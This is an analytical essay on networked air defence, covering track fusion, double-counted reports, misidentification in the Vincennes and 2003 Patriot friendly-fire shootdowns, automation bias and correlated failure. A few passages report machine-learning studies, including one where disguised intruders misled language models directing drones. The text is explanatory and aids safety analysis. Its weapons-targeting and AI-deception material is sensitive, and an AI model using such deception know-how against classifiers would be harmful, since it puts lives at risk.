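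The gain, K, is a number between 0 and 1. If the computer predicted that an aircraft would be 10,000 metres away, the radar measures 10,100 metres and K is 0.4, the new estimate is 10,040 metres. Raising the gain makes the estimate lag less when the aircraft turns, but also makes it follow the radar's errors more closely.

Matching detections to predicted positions works well while aircraft are far apart. When they fly close together, the computer may assign one aircraft's detection to the other's track. That shifts the next prediction, which makes another wrong assignment more likely. The best protection is to keep the region of uncertainty around each prediction small, but delay enlarges it. If a radar measures every 2 seconds but the link passes on updates only every 12, a distant user may have to predict 14 seconds ahead. An aircraft turning at 1 g, which is gentle for a fighter, strays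 about 20 metres from a straight-line prediction in 2 seconds and about 960 metres in 14. Bath also calculated that the radios should lose no more than one message in 100 to one in 1,000, and wrote in 2002 that many military links were not that reliable.

With good links, a network of radars tracks aircraft better than any one of them alone. When an aircraft fades from one radar, another fills the gap, and a radar can lower its detection threshold for an object that another radar is already tracking. An airborne radar that updates slowly tends to confuse neighbouring aircraft. According to Bath, matching its detections to a track that also includes a faster radar's measurements can make this confusion at least ten times less likely.

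### Combining estimates, and counting one twice

Once the computer has decided that two reports concern the same object, it can combine them. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the typical errors of the two position estimates. If the errors are independent, the best combination is an average that gives more weight to the more accurate report, and its error σ is given by

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

Two estimates with errors of 100 metres each combine into one with an error of about 71 metres. If one of them has an error of only 50 metres, the combined error is about 45 metres, so adding a poor radar to a good one improves the estimate slightly.

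Two radars' errors are independent if knowing one does not help predict the other. Radars that share a source of error, such as the same wrong reference point, are not independent. For two equally accurate estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes σ² = σ₁² × (1 + ρ)/2. With a correlation of 0.9, combining two estimates with 100-metre errors reduces the error to about 97 metres, and combining a hundred would reduce it only to about 95 metres.

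A network can also create a correlation by passing reports around. Suppose ship A estimates an aircraft's position with an error of 100 metres and sends the estimate to ships B, C and D. B and C each forward it to D as their own, so D receives three identical reports. If D's computer treats them as independent, it calculates an error of 58 metres, although only A measured the position. The computer then searches too small a region and may reject a correct detection that falls outside it.

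Besides relaying, *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), a paper on drones that track objects at sea, lists overlapping observations, shared starting assumptions and shared models of how objects move as causes. One remedy in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) is for each unit to send only what is new in its latest measurement. Another is to check whether measurements differ from predictions by more than the stated error allows. If they do, this suggests that somebody has overlooked a correlation or a timing fault.

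Where nobody knows the correlation, engineers can use covariance intersection. For a single coordinate, it replaces the formula above with

1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1 that the computer chooses to make the result as precise as it can. Because the weights add up to 1, the two reports can never both count in full. Two 100-metre errors give 100 metres whatever the weight, and ship D would have kept A's original figure. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through the same case and describes the difference between the cautious and the optimistic result as the price of not knowing the correlation.

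Covariance intersection gives up less accuracy when the reports have different strengths. A radar measures distance far more accurately than direction. One radar might have an error of 10 metres from east to west and 200 metres from north to south, while another, viewing the target at a right angle to the first, has those errors reversed. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate is good to about 10 metres both ways. Covariance intersection gives about 14 metres, still far better than 200. But the method protects only against unknown correlation. If a radar reports an error of 100 metres when its actual error is a kilometre, the combined estimate will also be wrong, and its stated error will be too small.

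### Sharing tracks or sharing measurements

Link 16 mostly avoids double counting by not combining positions. The units agree on which of them has the best track of an object, and only that unit transmits it, an arrangement called reporting responsibility. Every other unit can choose between its own track and the best remote one. Each message contains only about six numbers, so the method works over slow radios. But the network gains no accuracy from the radars whose tracks nobody sends.

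The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which APL conceived in the 1970s for the US Navy, shares the radars' raw measurements instead. According to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an article by APL's staff, every unit receives every other unit's measurements of distance, direction and elevation angle. All units run the same calculations on them, so they all produce the same tracks. A procedure called gridlock first aligns the radars with one another. According to an editorial note in the 2018 reprint of Bath (2002), more than 140 ships, aircraft and Marine Corps land units had the system.

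Raw measurements are safer to combine than finished tracks because each radar's random errors are independent of the others', and a computer can count each measurement once. Bath showed that combining the measurements of two identical radars also doubles the update rate and cuts the lag behind a manoeuvring target to a quarter, while combining two finished tracks leaves the lag within each track unchanged. The advantage nearly disappears for an object that cannot manoeuvre, such as part of a ballistic missile coasting above the atmosphere. It also depends on how well the radars are aligned. If their fixed errors are larger than the region of uncertainty, it can be better to let each radar build its own track and compare the tracks afterwards.

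CEC's data are accurate enough for a ship to fire at an aircraft that its own radar has never detected, and to guide the missile most of the way using another ship's radar. This is the best evidence for the opening premise, since the network gives the crew the position of an aircraft they would otherwise know nothing about. It also means the crew has no radar data of its own to compare with the network's.

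### Where an object is, and what it is

Adding radars to a network improves position estimates, but identification still relies on a few sources, most of which do not depend on the number of radars.

| Source | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A valid coded reply marks a friend | A friend with a fault or the wrong codes stays silent |
| Data link | A friendly unit reports its own position and identity | Units outside the network report nothing |
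| Flight plans | A civil flight is due at this place and time | Flights run late, and records may be missing |
| Flight profile | Height, speed and route fit a certain type | Different types fly alike, and a pilot can imitate one |
| Emissions | Radar or radio signals match a certain type | An aircraft can keep its transmitters off |

Ten more radars would improve the measurement of an aircraft's flight profile, but only up to a point. If a bomber and an airliner both fly at 230 metres per second, measuring their speed to within one metre per second doesn't help tell them apart.

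CEC shares identities as well as measurements. The operators of one designated unit enter rules for classifying tracks by IFF replies, speed, and position relative to borders and air routes. Every unit applies these rules, which removes contradictory labels. But if five ships display the same track as hostile, they have all applied the same rules to the same data, so their agreement is not confirmation, just as the three copies of ship A's report were not.

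In an endorsement published with the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, distinguished between an aircraft's position and its identity. He wrote that the Aegis sensor data from the USS Vincennes had been accurate, but that the system "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Before anyone called the airliner an F-14, it carried the label "unidentified assumed hostile", which meant that the crew lacked evidence of its identity and assumed it was hostile as a precaution. Crowe argued that the crew would probably have acted no differently had that label stayed. He was defending the captain, but if he was right, the most advanced naval radar of its day tracked Flight 655 precisely and gave the crew almost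 nothing to distinguish it from a fighter.

Other evidence was just as ambiguous. Civil air routes covered more than half of the Gulf, so being in one proved little. The aircraft's altitude was consistent with either an airliner or an attacker. The Vincennes detected no radar signals that would have identified it, and Crowe listed this among the uncertainties the captain could not resolve. Carlson, aboard the USS Sides, had taken the same lack of signals as evidence against an F-14. Both ships had this information, and sharing it again would not have settled what to infer from it.

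### How an accurate track gets a wrong label

A label belongs to the computer's record of an aircraft, and that record can end up following the wrong aircraft. If the network has identified one aircraft as friendly and another as hostile, and the two pass close to each other, it may assign each one's detections to the other's record. The screen still shows both positions correctly, but the labels are swapped. Bath points out that the defenders may then fire at the friendly aircraft and leave the hostile one alone.

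Designers can make such swaps rarer by accepting a detection only if it lies very close to the predicted path. But then one aircraft's detections may split into two tracks. Crews may fire at the same aircraft twice, or lose confidence in the picture because they know from another source that only one aircraft is there. Rules that are too loose can merge two neighbouring aircraft into one track with one label, which is dangerous if only one is hostile.

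A label can also be wrong from the start because it came from another source, as probably happened with the stray military code aboard the Vincennes. The ship's IFF equipment accepted replies only from a certain band of distances, called a range gate, and the gate did not follow the airliner's radar track unless somebody moved it by hand.

The reuse of the airliner's old track number caused similar trouble. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, recounts that Captain Rogers asked about that number and was told that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the American jet that now had the number, which was approaching its carrier. The mix-up would explain the report that Crowe called the most puzzling mistake, but this account is a later reconstruction. In 1988 the investigators could not reconcile the reported descent with the recorded data. CEC now automatically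 gives each object the same number on every unit, which should prevent this confusion but does not ensure that the label under the number is right.

On Endsley's scale, fusion is strong on perception. It also handles a small part of projection, because a computer with an accurate speed and heading can calculate where an aircraft will be in ten seconds if it does not turn. Understanding what the aircraft is depends on the few sources in the table, and predicting what its pilot intends depends largely on that understanding. Crews do not necessarily identify aircraft better. A sailor on the Vincennes looked for the flight in the printed schedule and reported that it was not listed. Cox blames this partly on the dark operations room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the late departure. Software would have converted the time zone. Adding timetables and flight plans to a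 network can therefore improve identification more than adding another radar.

### What learned classifiers add

Since 2025, researchers and manufacturers have published several attempts to use machine learning to infer identity and intent from the data. The attempt closest to operational use is from Lockheed Martin (2026), which reported the first flight in which an AI model put its own identification of another object on a pilot's display. The model, aboard an F-35 fighter in Nevada, sorted out ambiguous radar and radio emissions. Engineers then labelled new emitters and retrained it within minutes for the next flight, which matters because an enemy can change its signals. But the company gave no accuracy figures, and a model that relies on emissions cannot identify an aircraft that isn't transmitting.

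Some radars can also measure how strongly an aircraft reflects at different points along its length, which gives a rough outline of its shape. In *Teaching large language models to see in radar*, Bi, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave such profiles as text to two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with up to 20 examples of each aircraft type. Their method reached 91 percent on simulated profiles of 12 aircraft types, but at most 57 percent on real radar profiles of only three types, where guessing would score 33. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But a conventional classifier with 20 examples beat the language models on both sets, and its score also fell, from 98 to 84 percent, which suggests that the simulated aircraft were easier to recognise.

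Most of the public research relies on simulated data, which is a weakness. *Air Target ISAR Recognition Based on Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* uses simulated radar images to train and test the recognition of six aircraft because no measured set is publicly available. *Explainable Recognition of Complex Flight Maneuvers via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* uses loops and rolls from a flight simulator for a similar reason. Armed forces have recordings that these researchers lack, so secret systems may be considerably better, although outsiders cannot check this.

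Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, tried to recognise eight types of aircraft and missile mainly from how they move. They simulated 500 trajectories of 20 seconds for each type, and combined evidence from three classifiers and from successive seconds of data. The combined method was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the best single classifier. The gain was modest, perhaps because all three classifiers used the same measurements and tended to fail on the same aircraft. For air-to-air missiles and small drones, the method settled on the right type within the first second in more than 95 percent of trajectories. This supports the case for automatic defence against missiles, at least in simulation.

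The method did worse at separating bombers from airliners and military from civilian helicopters, where a mistake would kill passengers. Bhutia and colleagues therefore let it answer "one of these two", and counted that answer as correct for either type when scoring whole trajectories. An answer of "bomber or airliner" is useful to a pilot who can look for more evidence, but it is not enough to decide whether an automatic weapon should fire. The simulated airliners also flew at only 75 to 105 metres per second, typical of an approach to landing. Iran Air 655 was flying at about 195 metres per second when the Vincennes fired. That speed is outside the study's range for airliners and inside its range for fighters, so a classifier trained on these data could easily have repeated the crew's mistake.

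The same study reports 93 percent accuracy in predicting intent, but its labels come from rules about aircraft type and geometry. The rules label an armed type hostile if it points at the observer and closes in, and label an airliner suspicious if it does the same. The figure therefore measures how well the software reproduces the researchers' rules, and does not directly measure how well it predicts what pilots mean to do. When Bhutia and colleagues added strong random noise to the data, accuracy fell to about 75 percent. They also acknowledged that the method assumes a single target and does not model deception.

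*AeroIntent* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, based on 990 simulated drone flights with five purposes: passing through, reconnaissance, probing a boundary, striking and escaping. The researchers tested their model on flight patterns that were not in its training data. The model combined radar, one camera image and a description of each purpose. It chose the right purpose 72 percent of the time, even though the researchers had told it where the protected site was. On a score that gives the five purposes equal weight, it reached about 70, against 62 for the best model that used only the flight path. A conventional network that combined radar and camera images scored only about 51, so adding a source can make the result worse if the software uses it badly. Simulated drones also disguise an attack as a passing flight only if someone has programmed them to.

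*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) included a disguise in its simplified simulation. Language models directed drones that had to stop intruders and leave birds and civilian drones alone, and the models saw a reference picture of each object. The more capable of the two models never lost a drone by colliding with a harmless object in five trials. But when the intruders were shown using pictures of real drones built from stuffed birds, it dropped them from pursuit in about 60 percent of its decisions, up from between 1 and 16 percent. Adding one sentence to its instructions to warn of disguised intruders reduced this to between 0 and 25 percent. Mechanical parts were visible in the pictures even without the warning, so the model had the evidence it needed but used it well only after being told what to look for.

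## Misclassification and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Misclassification means giving a tracked object the wrong label. A network's ability to identify the objects it tracks had its best-documented wartime test in 2003, when the United States and its allies took about 60 Patriot batteries to the invasion of Iraq. American batteries intercepted about nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen, and a third friendly jet fired on a battery that had targeted it.

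### Two errors and one threshold

Software that labels tracks can label a friend hostile, which is a false alarm, or an enemy harmless, which is a miss. Someone has to set the threshold for how closely a track must match the stored criteria before the software labels it hostile. Lowering the threshold catches more unusual enemies but also mislabels more friends that fly like them, and raising it has the opposite effect. Reducing both errors takes better evidence, such as a dependable IFF reply.

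How often a hostile label is right also depends on the base rate, the share of all tracks that are hostile. Suppose that 1 track in 4,000 is hostile, and that the system flags 99 percent of hostile tracks and 0.1 percent of the others. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged track is hostile:

P(hostile | flagged) = P(flagged | hostile) × P(hostile) / P(flagged)

If 1 in 4,000 tracks is hostile, then 4 million tracks would include 1,000 hostile ones. A system that flags 99 percent of hostile tracks and 0.1 percent of harmless ones would flag 990 hostile tracks and 3,999 harmless ones, so only about one flagged track in five would be hostile. For 95 percent of its flags to be right, it could mislabel only about 1 harmless track in 77,000.

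A stricter threshold raises that share but also means missing more hostile tracks. The table assumes that the scores of hostile and harmless tracks follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Hostile tracks missed, out of 1,000 | Harmless tracks flagged, out of 3,999,000 | Share of flagged tracks that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2 | 24,800 | 4% |
| As in the example | 10 | 4,000 | 20% |
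| Stricter | 78 | 130 | 88% |

A commander may still have reason to fire at a track that is probably friendly. In 1991 a Scud missile got past a Patriot battery with a timing fault and killed 28 Americans in a barracks, as The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) recounts. If a flagged track has a 20 percent chance of being such a missile and an 80 percent chance of being a two-seat jet, holding fire would lead to an average of 5.6 deaths and firing to 1.6, assuming that the missile would hit a crowded building and that the interceptor would stop it. If the friendly aircraft might instead be an airliner with 200 people aboard, firing would lead to an average of 160 deaths. The right threshold for firing therefore depends on which other aircraft are in the area, and that can change within an hour.

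### How the example compares with the war

The 99 percent and 0.1 percent in the example are invented. The figure of 1 in 4,000 comes from the published summary of a classified study of Patriot's performance in Iraq by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, during 30 days in which Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is about 4,600 sorties per missile, which the board rounded to 4,000.

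One sortie could produce many tracks, because several batteries could each see the same aircraft many times. The board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions and warned that at this scale even very unlikely failures could kill friendly crews. But these observations were not independent chances of error, because a jet that resembles a missile at one moment probably still resembles one a second later.

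If the system had judged each sortie exactly once, an error rate of 0.1 percent would have produced 41 false labels. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who accompanied a Patriot unit, found that false missile tracks had appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion, according to Military.com's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004). Some of these tracks were friendly aircraft, as his investigation for CBS-11 News (2004) also found, but others corresponded to no real object, so his count can't be converted into an error rate for aircraft.

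Almost all the false tracks ended without a launch. In an interview that The Register quoted, Riggs described a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, running into a command post and shouting "Don't shoot!" In other cases the system corrected its own label. Nobody has published how many errors people caught and how many the software caught.

### The Tornado of 23 March

A Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait after the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile. According to the Ministry of Defence, the criteria programmed into Patriot's computer were very broad because they covered the many types of such missile available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent towards its base. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to pose a threat with. Whoever programmed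 them had in effect chosen a low threshold for classifying an object as a missile, which was better suited to a war against an unknown enemy.

The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria for the label, so a crew that then took it as confirmation of the label would have counted the same evidence twice. The Tornado's IFF had passed a ground check before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the jet answered any challenge during its mission. It concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the label and the launch.

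Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, doubted parts of this account. He told The Register that the battery had apparently not been recording its data, so nobody could be certain that it had challenged the jet properly. He also asked how software could mistake a subsonic aircraft for a missile like the American HARM, which flies at about twice the speed of sound. The criteria may have been broad enough to allow this, because a rule meant to cover the world's anti-radiation missiles has to accept a wide range of speeds.

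FlightGlobal reported that the crew's main task was to watch for ballistic missiles and that the battery had successfully engaged one the day before. The battery lacked Mode 1 codes and a direct link to headquarters, and its operators were newly trained. Its Mode 4 interrogator was working. The inquiry's summary does not give the position of the engagement-mode switch, but it describes the crew launching the missile.

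John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who led its study of the shootdowns, thought the crew had under ten seconds to decide (*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, 2007). The British inquiry thought they had a minute. The difference matters because the inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change, which they might have been able to do if they had a minute.

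US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) examined the case with a method that looks for dangerous interactions between parts that may each be working as intended. The method suits this case well because, although the Tornado's IFF had failed, the computer applied the criteria it had, the Patriot crew followed their training, and the pilot flew the published return procedure.

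### The F-16 that fired back

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot thought the radar belonged to an enemy missile site and fired a HARM at it. The missile damaged the radar but caused no reported casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), which covered an Army briefing on the war's lessons, reports that the battery's crew had left it in automatic mode while they took cover and that the system had identified the jet as a foe. The main public accounts do not specify which rule produced that label or the state of the F-16's IFF and the battery's communications. Of the three events, this one came closest to full delegation because the crew had left the console. The battery had not launched when the pilot fired, and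 it is unknown whether it would have.

The pilot also misclassified the radar, which was American. Patriot had shot down the Tornado a day earlier. Allied aircrews became noticeably more tense within Patriot's range, according to a history by Benjamin Lambeth quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. When a Patriot locked on to their aircraft, some crews released chaff, strips that confuse radar, and manoeuvred hard while calling for someone to stop the battery. A false label can therefore endanger people even if the battery never fires, and a count of shootdowns leaves out that harm.

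### The F/A-18 of 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders evidently wanted another check before any launch. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave their computers in automatic mode. The computer could still choose a target, but no missile could launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told the air defence headquarters, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same identification and decided that the missile was heading for the battery and the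 troops it was protecting. The matching reports made operators at all three posts "increasingly confident" that they were seeing one real missile.

The tactical director, who was in charge at the headquarters, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten. Making the launchers ready caused them to fire two interceptors, which killed White.

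The Washington Post wrote that the headquarters had ordered the launch. The wording of Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, is closer to Hawley's version. According to the summary, the headquarters ordered the battery to "launch status", two missiles then launched, and soldiers had violated the proper procedures for reaching that status. If Hawley is right, the order was only to prepare, but it led to a launch because of a safeguard meant to restore a human decision.

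Hawley also disputes Central Command's account that operators mistook an aircraft for a missile. In Hawley's account, radar interference created a false missile track. The interceptors were PAC-3s, a newer type that turns on its own seeker as it nears the target, and with no missile there, the seeker detected the F/A-18 instead. Postol proposed a similar cause in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), suggesting that closely spaced batteries had picked up one another's radar signals.

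This disagreement affects what IFF could have done. The reported findings do not list a fault in White's equipment as a cause. If the computer mislabelled the real jet, a valid IFF reply might have corrected the label. If the track was false, the battery would have been challenging empty sky and would have received no reply, just as it would from a missile.

Central Command took no disciplinary action. Hawley recalls that a later Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and showed hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

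### Nine missiles and two jets

American Patriot units shot down two friendly jets in 41,000 sorties, or about one per 20,000. But they engaged only 11 targets, and the other nine were missiles, so friendly fire made up 18 percent of engagements. Hawley called that rate unacceptable.

Eleven engagements are too few to measure the risk precisely. If each carried the same independent risk, two errors in 11 would be statistically consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. The percentage also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired ten times as many at the defended areas and Patriots had engaged all of them, the same two losses would have made up about 2 percent of engagements, but flying near a Patriot battery would have been no safer.

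The interceptions were a substantial achievement. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight. But concern about chemical warheads led the coalition to seek interceptions at high altitude, which were harder to achieve. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counted all nine as destroyed and credited Patriot with saving many lives.

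Threatening missiles that Patriot failed to engage are harder to count. An Army history did not fully explain why Patriots had not engaged several other Iraqi missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. The Defense Science Board stated that batteries engaged every missile that threatened an area Patriot was assigned to defend. The others may have been heading elsewhere, in which case ignoring them was correct.

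The premise about identity thus held only in part. Patriot recognised missiles that threatened a defended area, but it sometimes displayed a missile where there was none. A crew deciding whether to fire needs displayed missiles to be real, and test results that give only the share of missiles detected do not measure how often they are.

### Undisciplined automation

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to explain the shootdowns. He was concerned about operators' lack of vigilance and their "absolute trust in automation". The researchers read the investigators' reports, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. They traced the problem to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

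Hawley called the first cause "undisciplined automation". Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without establishing what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Developers assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested this, and warnings about the weakness did not reach the crews' training. The crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. They practised fixed drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in the most important positions.

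An engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of error. Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is crowded and tracks are ambiguous. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. But crews had a reason to use it against ballistic missiles, because those engagements are too fast and complex for people to control each step. The Army's confidence in the mode grew after the 1991 Gulf War.

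In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against relying on it, so he had a personal stake in the explanation he gave later. But the Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion. It described the operating method as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, which made it a poor match for a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

Hawley concluded that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Removing the crews, as the Army had prepared them, may therefore have changed little, as a supporter of delegation could argue. But those crews are weak evidence of how people would perform if their training covered false alarms and they knew when the system's classification tends to be wrong. Experiments on automation bias test this more directly.

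### Whether better links would have saved the jets

Another reply is that the 2003 network was unfinished. The evidence for this is strongest in the Tornado case. A working IFF would have prevented that launch, and tighter criteria or access to the wider air picture probably would have too. The Defense Science Board named poor IFF and poor shared awareness as two of the three main shortfalls. It found that Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships could not reliably match one another's tracks, and that a battery could be "very much alone". Raytheon's spokesman likewise emphasised to MIT Technology Review the parts of the problem that went beyond Patriot.

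The reply is less convincing for the F/A-18, because both batteries were in contact with the headquarters, and sharing their reports made everyone more confident in a mistake. Software that recognised false tracks might have prevented the launch, but faster links between the same three posts would only have spread the error sooner. Connecting the headquarters to someone who knew where White was might have helped, if that information had arrived within seconds and the operators had matched it to the right track.

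Adding batteries improves the measurement of an aircraft's path but can make the aircraft harder to identify. According to Government Executive, the Army's briefing described earlier exercises in which so many systems challenged the same aircraft that the aircraft's IFF equipment became overloaded and jammed. The briefing said that too few aircraft were positively identified and that there were "too many points of failure". It recommended manual operation and better procedures, such as safe areas for friendly aircraft.

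### What changed, and whether it worked

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, made the quickest change. After the F/A-18 was lost, it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This gave the decision to people with a wider view, but Hawley pointed out that a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be obtained. No more missiles came, so the rule went untested during the war. The Air Force still held that authority in 2017.

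The British response concentrated on the aircraft. According to the Ministry of Defence, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that a controller check every aircraft's IFF after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every kind of IFF failure. The US Army added satellite radio to battalion headquarters and changed the software to improve classification and track matching.

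It also added a setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley described in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The setting prevents the computer from firing until an operator consents to the engagement. It replaced the practice of holding launchers on standby, so a crew could make a launcher ready without firing it. Weapon Safe addressed the confusion that preceded White's death, but an operator who believes a false label can still consent to firing.

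The software was slower to improve. In 2006 the Army tested a version meant to correct many of the faults from Iraq, along with a new coordination centre for battalion headquarters. Hawley reported that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003, and the lost or wrongly matched tracks that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews were inadequately trained, so it is impossible to tell from the results which faults were the software's and which were theirs, and a unit in combat would have had the same difficulty.

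In its report for 2009, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, said the next version of Patriot met most of its objectives in ground tests but made both kinds of classification error. It engaged some targets it should have left alone and failed to engage others it should have attacked. The Army could not test Mode 5, a newer form of IFF, because civil aviation authorities had safety concerns. A year later DOT&E reported that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training.

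False tracks were still a known problem in 2017, when DOT&E described an upgrade intended to reduce them and improve identification. The Army finished the operational test that November, and DOT&E said the data supported putting the upgrade into service. The detailed results are classified, so the public record does not show how often the newer software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile.

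By 2017 the Army had begun giving trainees examples like those from Iraq and teaching them to question the computer's labels. But Hawley found that courses were not substantially longer, that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He had written in Armed Forces Journal that operators need several years of full-time work just to reach an intermediate level.

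In June 2025 Patriot crews defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles. TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asking listeners to imagine being the tactical director there, a first lieutenant aged "25 or 26".

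## Correlated failure in networked defences

In April 2003 two Patriot batteries and their headquarters all identified Nathan White's F/A-18 as a missile, and each matching report made the operators more confident. Extra sources help with errors that affect each source separately, but they help much less with correlated failure, in which several sources are wrong together because they share a cause. Supporters of delegation rely on agreement between sources when they argue that a network's errors are rare and that more sources remove them.

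### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose that three sources each label a harmless aircraft hostile 1 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three are wrong about the same aircraft is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each source's errors come from something that affects all three, such as a fault in software they all run. That cause alone makes them wrong together in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of cases, or one in a thousand. The remaining errors are still independent and add less than one in a million. Nine-tenths of the errors behave just as the designers hoped, but joint failure is a thousand times more common.

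| Number of sources, all wrong together | All errors independent | A tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

If sources share a tenth of their errors, a second source is well worth adding, but a third adds little protection and a fifth adds almost none. To reduce joint failures among three sources to two in a million, engineers would have to cut the share of common errors from one in ten to one in 10,000.

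The difference matters most when attackers are rare. Suppose that 1 track in 4,000 is hostile, as before, and that each source catches 99 percent of hostile tracks. When all three sources label a track hostile, the operator sees the same three labels whether or not the sources' errors are independent. If the errors are independent, the track has a 99.6 percent chance of being hostile. If a tenth of the false alarms share a cause, the chance is about 20 percent.

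The parts of a networked defence can fail together in many ways. Batteries with the same software misjudge the same aircraft, and classifiers trained on the same recordings or simulations have the same gaps. If several radars take their time, position or direction of north from one reference, an error in that reference affects them all. A degraded data link can block reports from friendly aircraft to every unit that needs them. A mistake in one unit's label spreads when the network copies the label to other units.

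Enemy deception is harder to include in the arithmetic because it isn't random. An enemy who learns how to make a classifier misread an object can do so at a chosen moment, in every unit that runs that classifier. The error rate measured in peacetime tests would then be a poor guide to the rate in battle.

### Programs written separately

The shared tenth is only an illustration, and designers have long tried to reduce the real figure. One method, N-version programming, has separate teams write the same program, runs all the versions in parallel and accepts the majority's answer. It depends on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

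Knight and Leveson had programmers at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, without communicating. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor, a task close to air defence. In a million tests, the versions were extremely reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

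*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) attributes such results partly to shared background, since programmers with the same training, language and reference books tend to misread a specification in the same way. But programs can fail together even without a common misreading, because some inputs are harder than others. If three programs each fail half the time on the hardest 2 percent of inputs and never on the rest, each fails 1 percent of the time overall. On a hard input all three fail one time in eight, so they fail together once in 400 cases, compared with once in a million if the failures were independent. In air defence, a hard input might be a friendly jet that descends towards a battery without answering the IFF challenge, as the Tornado did.

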